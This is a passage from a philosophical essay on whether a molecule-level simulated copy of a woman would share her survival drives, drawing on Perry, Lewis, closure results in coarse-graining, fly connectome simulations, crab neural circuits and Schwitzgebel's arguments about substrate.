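Putnam's example of jealousy is more useful to Sahil because looking after something is also a wide state. Nobody can look after a dog that doesn't exist. If we describe the original and the copy narrowly, both are trying to keep warm. But only the original is looking after the thing that does her thinking by doing so, and a narrow description leaves that out because it covers only what the two women share.

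The felt urge probably doesn't depend on reference either. If Chalmers is right that systems with the same organisation have the same experiences, the copy feels as cold as the original, whatever she means by "cold". Some theories imply otherwise. The blog post *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* mentions tracking theories, which are neither functionalist nor biological. They hold that what an experience is like depends on what it tracks in the world. Fred Dretske, who defended a version based on an organism's history, accepted that Swampman would have no experiences. On such a theory, if the copy's feeling of cold came to track simulated instead of real temperature, the feeling might change over the years without her being able to notice. Chalmers's objection to dancing qualia would apply to this slower change too.

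### Wanting to live as a thought about oneself

A desire to live, unlike a belief about temperature, is about oneself. In 1979, the philosopher John Perry described following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. Eventually, Perry realised that the sack was in his own trolley. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped to fix the sack only when he believed "I am making a mess".

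Lewis developed a similar idea in the same year with a story about two gods, one living on the tallest mountain and the other on the coldest. Each knows every fact about the world, including where both gods live, but neither knows which god he is. Lewis concluded that there are beliefs that no description of the world can express. Someone with such a belief takes himself to have a certain property, such as living on the coldest mountain. A desire to live would then be a wish to have the property of staying alive, and the original and the copy both have that wish.

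"I" refers to whoever is thinking it. Unlike "water", it doesn't take time in a new environment to change what it refers to, so the copy's first thought "I want to live" is about the copy. Her name may take longer to change its reference. If the original is called Maria and the copy thinks "Maria must keep warm", she is arguably thinking about a woman on Earth. When she thinks "I must keep warm", she is thinking about herself, even though she believes she is that woman. She refers to herself whether she is a pattern or part of a machine, and she doesn't need to know which.

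If the word "live" works like "water", it may refer to the biological process that Boden describes, which the copy isn't undergoing. The copy would then be wishing to continue something she isn't doing. But people who want to live usually also want to go on thinking, have more experiences and see how their children turn out. Chalmers counts "experience" among the words whose reference doesn't shift between environments, so the copy can want to go on having experiences in the same sense as the original.

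Perry's shopper also shows that a warning to the copy would have to make clear that it is about her. Suppose she reads in a simulated newspaper that aliens are running a copy of a woman called Maria on a computer with a failing fan. She might feel sorry for that copy, and might even know everything the aliens know about the computer, as Lewis's gods know everything about their mountains. But she would have no reason of her own to turn a dial on her wall until she realised that she was that copy.

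### The comparison with the pancreas

Someone who thinks the copy wants to live can explain her neglect of the host computer as ignorance. Nobody knew that people need a pancreas to control their blood sugar until 1889, when Oskar Minkowski and Joseph von Mering removed a dog's pancreas and the dog developed diabetes. People who lived before then wanted to survive as much as we do, although they had never thought about what the pancreas does. On this view, the copy also wants to survive but doesn't know that this requires a working fan.

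This is a good argument about the desire to live. A desire for something doesn't have to include every condition for getting it, or nobody would ever have wanted to live. The copy's thoughts don't refer to the host computer, but that doesn't prevent it from wanting to live, since our ancestors wanted to live even though their thoughts didn't refer to this function of the pancreas.

However, Sahil has a good answer, which is that our ancestors didn't need to think about the pancreas because their bodies looked after it. When blood sugar rises after a meal, cells in the pancreas detect this and release insulin, which lowers it. When blood sugar falls, other cells release a hormone that makes the liver put sugar back into the blood. Blood vessels feed the pancreas, and nerves and hormones from the gut help to control it. If the insulin-producing cells fail, the person becomes very thirsty and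 loses weight, so she knows something is wrong even if she doesn't know what. As the example of the failing fan showed, nothing in the copy looks after the host computer in this way.

The body's protection can also fail. In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin, and the loop no longer works. Before doctors began treating patients with insulin in 1922, most children with the disease died within a few years, however much they wanted to live. Patients now measure their blood sugar and inject insulin, or wear a pump that does it for them. Their desire to live is no more genuine than that of earlier patients, but they can do much more to stay alive. The copy is like a patient before 1922 who also has no symptoms.

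The comparison therefore supports the copy's defender on whether she wants to live, and Sahil on how well she is equipped to do so.

### Which drives depend on reference

A regulatory loop can work without referring to anything. A thermostat regulates temperature without any concept of it, and the copy's shivering raises her simulated temperature whatever her words refer to. The loop's history matters only on a theory like Millikan's, where it determines what the shivering is for but not whether it happens. A real stake doesn't depend on reference either, as the candle flame shows. The felt urge depends on reference only if a tracking theory is true.

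To want to live, the copy only has to refer to herself, which she can't fail to do if she can think at all. She needs to refer to things outside herself only for more specific desires, such as wanting this room to be warmer or somebody to fix the fan. The slow-switching and Swampman cases cast doubt only on these specific desires.

Sahil's claim that copying cuts the copy's reference to what keeps her running is therefore weaker than his claim about integration. If the usual view of slow switching is right, she can refer to the host computer's temperature on her first night, yet she does nothing about it. Conversely, pancreas cells presumably have no thoughts about blood sugar, yet they keep it under control. Sahil may not object to this conclusion, since he uses "reference" for both knowing about a thing and caring about it. He says he now prefers "sensitivity", which better describes what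 the copy lacks.

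## How fine must the simulation be?

The aliens copy every molecule in the bedroom, which may be far more detail than they need. A coarser simulation would take less computation, and anyone who tries to copy a human brain in practice will have to leave out most of the detail. Whether a coarser copy would keep the original's drives depends on which details affect those drives.

### When a grain is fine enough

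Choosing a simulation's grain means choosing a rule for grouping detailed states together. For example, skin temperature varies slightly from point to point, but a simulation that stores only the mean treats every pattern with that mean as the same state. We can write x for the detailed state and f(x) for the grouped state, where f takes the mean in this example.

A simulation is detailed enough to reproduce a drive if its simplified state, together with what happens to the person from outside, determines what the drive does next. If the simulation lumps two detailed states together, the drive must respond to the same outside events in the same way in both. The states that follow must also be lumped together, or the simulation could respond correctly now and wrongly a minute later.

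Barnett and Seth (2021), in *Dynamical independence*, express the second part as an equation:

f(ξ(x, t)) = η(f(x), t).

The function ξ carries the detailed state forward by a time t, and η does the same for the lumped state. The equation holds if running the detailed system and then lumping the result gives the same answer as lumping first and then running the simpler system. For example, we can predict the average position and total momentum of the stars in a galaxy without knowing where any one star is. Barnett and Seth point out that an arbitrary lumping rule will almost certainly fail this test.

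Where chance plays a part, even the full details don't fix the next state. Barnett and Seth then measure how much the details would improve a prediction:

H(next lumped state | its own past) − H(next lumped state | its own past and the detailed past).

H is uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. If the difference is zero, the details add nothing, and if it is small, the simulation is nearly fine enough, which fits Godfrey-Smith's view that functional similarity comes in degrees.

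Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, call a difference of zero "informational closure". They also define causal closure, which holds if every detail that affects the future of the lumped state already shows up in the lumped state or its past. Their example is a program that adds a and b to get c. The value of c depends on a and b but not on what individual electrons in the computer are doing. Informational closure is about prediction and causal closure is about what makes a difference, but Rosas and colleagues prove that a lumped description has one exactly when it has the other. (For the result to tell us what would happen if somebody interfered with the system, the detailed description must leave nothing relevant out.)

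An adequate grain must determine the drive's response as well as satisfy closure. If we lump all possible states of the woman in bed into one, we can predict the next state perfectly, because it never changes, but we can't predict whether she will shiver.

Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, ask a similar question about consciousness. They look for the coarsest level of description that keeps every difference relevant to it, and they sort the main theories by where each puts that level. Different survival drives may require different levels, because a simulation detailed enough for shivering could be too coarse for wanting to live.

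### Two patches of skin

Suppose a person has only two patches of skin and shivers in proportion to the average signal from the sensors in them. The patches could be at 30 °C and 40 °C, or both at 35 °C. The mean is the same, so a simulation that stores only the mean would represent both cases identically.

If each sensor's signal is 37 − T, the uneven patches send 7 and −3, which average 2, and the even patches both send 2. (A negative signal could be a sensor firing more slowly than usual.) But if the sensors respond only below 33 °C, with a signal of 33 − T, the uneven patches send 3 and 0, and the even patches send nothing.

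| Temperatures of the patches | Mean | Average signal if sensors respond to 37 − T | Average signal if sensors respond only below 33 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 °C and 40 °C | 35 °C | 2 | 1.5 |
| 35 °C and 35 °C | 35 °C | 2 | 0 |

The mean therefore predicts shivering in a person with the first kind of sensor but not the second. If the two cases are equally likely, anyone who knows only the mean lacks exactly one bit of the information needed to predict how the second kind of skin will respond. Real skin doesn't respond in proportion to temperature either, because its cold-sensing nerve fibres typically fire fastest at around 25 °C and more slowly above or below that.

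A programmer might store the average signal instead of the mean temperature. That gets the present response right but can get the next one wrong. With sensors that respond only below 33 °C, two patches at 35 °C and two patches at 40 °C both give a signal of 0. If both pairs cool by 3 °C, the first reaches 32 °C and gives a signal of 1, while the second reaches 37 °C and still gives 0.

How fine the simulation must be also depends on the surroundings. Suppose the blanket covers only the second patch. In a room at 20 °C, the bare patch loses 10 per cent of its temperature difference from the room each minute, and the covered one loses 2 per cent. If the bare patch is at 30 °C and the covered one at 40 °C, the mean falls by 0.7 degrees in the first minute. If the temperatures are swapped, it falls by 1.1 degrees. The mean starts at 35 °C in both cases, so it is no longer enough to predict the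 later mean, and it fails for both kinds of sensor. If both patches were bare, the mean would fall by 1.5 degrees in either case and would again be enough for the first kind of sensor.

The remedy in all these cases is to store two temperatures instead of one, which still takes far less detail than tracking molecules. Nobody has shown how much more detail a simulation of a human brain would need, but researchers have begun to study the question in flies.

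### A simulated fly brain

By 2024, researchers had mapped the connections in the brain of an adult fruit fly. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) turned the map into a simulation of more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. The simulated neurons are very simple. Each one adds up its inputs, which leak away over time, and fires if its voltage rises from −52 to −45 millivolts. All the neurons follow the same rules, whatever their shape. Every synapse has the same strength, and the transmitter determines whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron. That strength was the only number the team chose freely, and they took the rest from the map and earlier studies.

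When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with. Shiu and colleagues activated simulated sugar-sensing neurons and tracked MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the proboscis. At a typical level of activation, MN9 fired in every run. After the team shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only one of 100 runs. A model that preserved only the overall mix of strengths, and not which connection had which strength, would therefore be too coarse to reproduce this response.

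They then tested the model against living flies, using light to activate 106 types of neurons, one type at a time. The model predicted that 11 types would make a fly extend its proboscis, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would have no effect, and it was wrong about four. In the model, some taste neurons that respond to low levels of salt also suppressed feeding, except when the sugar was strong. This was surprising because researchers had thought these neurons attracted flies to salt, but experiments confirmed both the suppression and the exception.

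The model's circuits for eating and drinking overlap. Of the 391 neurons that responded to water, 250 also responded to sugar. Shiu and colleagues silenced six types of neuron that the model predicted flies would need in order to drink, and silencing five of them made the flies drink less readily. Altogether, 91 per cent of the 164 predictions the team could test agreed with experiments. This figure overstates the model's accuracy, because most of the neuron types activated with light in one experiment didn't make the flies extend their proboscis, so a guess of "no effect" would usually have been right. Without that experiment, the figure is 84 per cent.

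These results are impressive for such crude neurons, but they concern a reflex more than a drive. In a living fly, hunger changes how strongly the sugar-sensing neurons respond, and thirst does the same for the water-sensing ones. The model leaves out these internal states, so it responds to sugar the same way however long ago the fly last ate, unless a researcher adjusts the input by hand. A wiring diagram with simple neurons seems nearly fine enough to reproduce proboscis extension but too coarse to reproduce hunger.

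### Giving the fly a body

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how the company, where Shiu now works, connected this model to a simulated body with 87 joints. The brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. In a video, the fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean simulated dust from its antennae, and then eats.

The simulated brain controls less of the fly's behavior than the video suggests. A real fly has over 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. Eon's fly uses a handful of them to steer separate programs, which the team trained to imitate the movements of real flies. The team chose by hand how strongly a given neuron turns the body or speeds it up. Eon Systems compares this to predicting what a car will do from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. The company also admits that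 hunger, learning and hormones are largely missing.

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, the neuroscientist Bing Wen Brunton and her team made a similar fly body walk using a model of a nematode worm's nervous system, which has about 300 neurons. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* explains that they trained another network to translate the worm model's motor signals into movements of the fly's legs. Srinivas Turaga, who was not involved, thinks almost any random network might make Eon's fly walk too. Shiu largely accepts the criticism and told The Transmitter that the fly isn't a full copy.

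A simulated animal may therefore walk to its food because of how its legs were trained. Researchers could test what the brain contributes by shuffling its wiring, as Shiu and colleagues did, then retraining the body and checking whether the animal still finds food. The aliens' copy wouldn't raise this doubt, because nobody trained her simulated muscles to make her look cold.

Some philosophers think it doesn't matter how finely a simulation models the inside of the brain, provided that every possible input leads to the right output. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, argues that any system with the same input-output properties as your brain would have a mind like yours, even a computer that looks up each response in an enormous set of spreadsheets.

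That condition is harder to meet for survival drives than it sounds. Pelczar assumes that the brain's inputs arrive at its sensory neurons, but the brain also gets information about the body through the blood. Neurons in the hypothalamus respond directly to their own temperature, and a hormone from fat tissue signals to the brain how much fat the body has stored. Pelczar could count these as inputs too, but the spreadsheets would then need an entry for every condition of the blood as well as every pattern of light and sound. Neither simulated fly comes close to matching an animal across that range of inputs.

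### Crab stomachs and temperature

The fly model also leaves out the temperature of the neurons. Experiments on crabs suggest when it is safe to leave temperature out. Crabs are cold-blooded, so their nerves warm and cool with the sea, and a circuit of about 30 neurons has to keep part of the stomach moving as the temperature changes. In 2010, Lamont Tang, Eve Marder and colleagues reported that warming this circuit from 7 °C to 23 °C made its rhythm about four times as fast, but the neurons kept firing at almost the same points in each cycle.

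Within this temperature range, a model of this circuit can leave out temperature if we only want to know the order in which the muscles contract and what share of each cycle they take, but it has to include temperature if we want to know how fast the stomach works.

At higher temperatures the rhythm breaks down, though it usually recovers when the circuit cools. The breakdown temperature varies from crab to crab, even among animals whose rhythms looked alike in cool water. An earlier study by Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Marder helps explain this variation. In 2004, they ran more than 20 million versions of a simplified computer model of the circuit, varying the strengths of the synapses and ion channels. About 2 per cent of the versions produced a realistic rhythm, and some of these had very different strengths from each other. Such differences may have no visible effect until the circuit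 is under stress. Shiu and colleagues cite work on the same part of the crab as evidence that wiring limits how a circuit can work but doesn't fully determine it.

A simulation's level of detail matters for survival drives because people need those drives most in extreme conditions. A coarse copy might behave exactly like the original on a hundred mild nights, then fail to wake up and find another blanket on the first cold one. Tests of the copy would have to include fevers, hunger and freezing rooms.

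Human neurons also may not be as tolerant of temperature changes as a crab's. They have been under less selection pressure to tolerate them, since the rest of the body keeps the brain close to 37 °C. A fever of 41 °C can make a person delirious. If the simulation left out the effect of temperature on neurons, the copy would stay clear-headed during such a fever, and so she would differ from the original when her life was in danger.

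### The same path or the same tendencies

In the discussion of the temperature loop, a perfect simulation was one that always reaches the same later state as the body. No digital computer could do this for a whole person. Physical quantities vary continuously, as far as anyone knows, while a computer rounds them to a limited number of digits. Chance also affects which way molecules move.

In a chaotic system, tiny differences soon become large. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz discovered this in 1961 when he restarted a weather simulation from a printout that gave one number as 0.506 instead of 0.506127. After a few simulated months, the weather bore no resemblance to the first run. If errors grow tenfold every second, a simulation that works to 16 digits stays accurate for about 16 seconds, and doubling the digits only doubles that time. Errors grow much faster for molecules in a liquid,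 because each collision magnifies them. The molecules in the aliens' copy would therefore diverge from the original's almost at once, and by morning the copy might have had different dreams.

But her temperature would not drift away from the original's in this way. Suppose two people without blankets start the night at 36.0 °C and 36.2 °C, with the values used earlier for the temperature loop. Both shiver and warm towards 36.7 °C, and the gap between them halves about every 13 minutes, so after an hour it is less than a hundredth of a degree. Regulation makes different paths converge, so small errors matter little in the regulatory loop.

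The same desire to live can lead to different behavior. The original might wake at three o'clock and fetch a second blanket while her copy sleeps until five, but it would be odd to conclude from this that the copy has a different desire. If we could rerun the original's night with a few molecules moving differently at the start, she might sleep until five too, and she would still be the same woman with the same wish to go on living.

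We should therefore ask whether the copy has the same tendencies, and Rosas and colleagues provide a way to say what that means. They treat two histories of a system as the same state if they give equal odds for every possible future:

p(future | first history) = p(future | second history).

Similarly, the copy has the same tendencies as the original if, in any given situation, she is as likely as the original to do anything that either of them might do. Suppose the original would fetch a second blanket on 80 out of 100 nights like this one. If the copy would also fetch one on 80 nights, she has the same tendency, even if they are different nights. She doesn't have it if she would fetch one on only 40, even if both women happened to fetch one last night.

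Rounding can change tendencies as well as paths. In the simple program for the temperature loop, the body warmed from 36.0 °C to 36.035 °C in the first minute. If the program kept only one decimal place, it would round this back to 36.0 every minute, and she would shiver forever without getting any warmer. The aliens could prevent this by keeping more digits. The rounding errors would then be much smaller than the random fluctuations in a living body, and it's hard to see how a drive could depend on differences that those fluctuations wipe out.

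### Simulating every atom

Someone who denies that the copy has survival drives might answer that the discussion so far concerns coarse simulations, and that the real question is whether any computer could have drives. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Eric Schwitzgebel distinguishes two kinds of biological naturalism that have different implications for more detailed simulations.

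One version of this view holds that ordinary computers lack an ability that consciousness requires. The ability might be visible from outside, such as coping with a complicated environment, or a broad feature of how the mind works, such as long-term memory. Schwitzgebel thinks defenders of this view must name the ability, then show both that consciousness requires it and that computers can't achieve it. He doubts this will be easy, because most of the abilities that scientists link to consciousness seem achievable by a computer in principle.

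On the other version, a computer could match a person in all these ways and still not be conscious, because it would lack some low-level process. Schwitzgebel gives two reasons to doubt this. Intelligent aliens have probably evolved in many parts of the universe from many different materials, and it would be a strange coincidence if only creatures like us were conscious. The view also implies that consciousness isn't needed for any of the things it seems to do for us, since two beings could learn, plan and cooperate equally well even if only one felt anything.

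If the aliens really have simulated every atom, the copy remembers, plans and copes with her bedroom as well as the original does, so the first version gives no grounds for objecting to her. Its defenders can only deny that anyone could build such a simulation, which may be true but is a separate question.

The second version survives in part. It depends on what the missing low-level process is supposed to be.

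| What a critic might say the copy lacks | Would simulating every atom supply it? |
|---|---|
| The effects of nitric oxide and protective spikes on her neurons | Yes |
| The slowing of her thoughts when her brain gets cold | Yes |
| Any effect of her blanket on the host computer's temperature | No |
| Hardware whose parts affect each other as skin, nerves and brain do | No, that depends on the type of computer |
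| A body that makes and repairs the parts she thinks with | No |

More detail answers the first two complaints but not the others, which are about how the simulation relates to the machine that runs it, or about what the machine is. Chandaria and colleagues describe a simulation as keeping the mathematical relations between a thing's parts and discarding the material. A finer simulation, such as a weather program that tracks every droplet instead of average rainfall, keeps more of the relations but still discards all the material.

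Greater accuracy doesn't help with Sahil's complaint either. Rosas and colleagues describe what happens in causally closed software as "shielded" from its hardware. The host computer can simulate the bedroom faithfully only because its temperature doesn't affect the result. If the computer began to make errors at 80 °C, she might notice something wrong while there was still time to act, but she would no longer be a faithful copy.

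Schwitzgebel's question about why the material should matter is harder to answer for a desire to live than for a real stake. A desire to live helps explain what a person does, so we would need a good reason to say that a copy who does all the same things lacks one. A real stake doesn't have to explain any of her behaviour. Someone who thinks a real stake requires a system to make its own parts can accept that the copy behaves exactly like the original and still deny that she has one, without any of the strangeness that Schwitzgebel finds in the case of consciousness.

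### How to test whether a detail matters

Experiments can test whether a particular detail matters to a particular drive. Researchers need to change the detail while holding fixed everything the coarser model tracks, then compare how likely the animal is to respond in various ways, in both harsh and mild conditions. If those probabilities change, the coarser model isn't adequate for that drive.

Shiu and colleagues did something close to this. Their model wrongly predicted that a type of neuron called Usnea was unimportant for feeding. They suspected that these cells use neuropeptides, which are signalling molecules that can act beyond the synapses. The model leaves these out. So they interfered with a gene that flies need to produce neuropeptides, but only in the Usnea cells. This affected feeding much as silencing the cells did. The result suggests that neuropeptides matter to how a fly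 starts to eat, although interfering with the gene could have harmed the cells in some other way.

A further experiment could show whether a model must track a detail as it changes or can treat it as constant. For example, researchers could try to hold an animal's adenosine, which normally builds up before sleep, at its average level all day. If the animal still became sleepy at the usual time, a model of sleep could include adenosine as a fixed number. If it didn't, the model would have to track its rise and fall.

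They could then add the detail to the simulation as an equation and see whether the predictions improve. Repeating this many times would test the fine-grained functionalists' view that the brain's chemistry is inseparable from its thinking. If the predictions became accurate after researchers added a few dozen molecules, a fairly coarse copy could have the same tendencies as the original. If every improvement revealed another molecule that mattered, the fine-grained functionalists would look right, and only a simulation like the aliens' would share the original's tendencies.

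Testing whether a detail matters to a felt urge is harder. If a drug blocked one molecule in a volunteer's brain and she said the cold no longer bothered her, we would have good reason to think the molecule affects the feeling. But if only the feeling changed, as with Joe's faded headache, nothing she said or did would show it.
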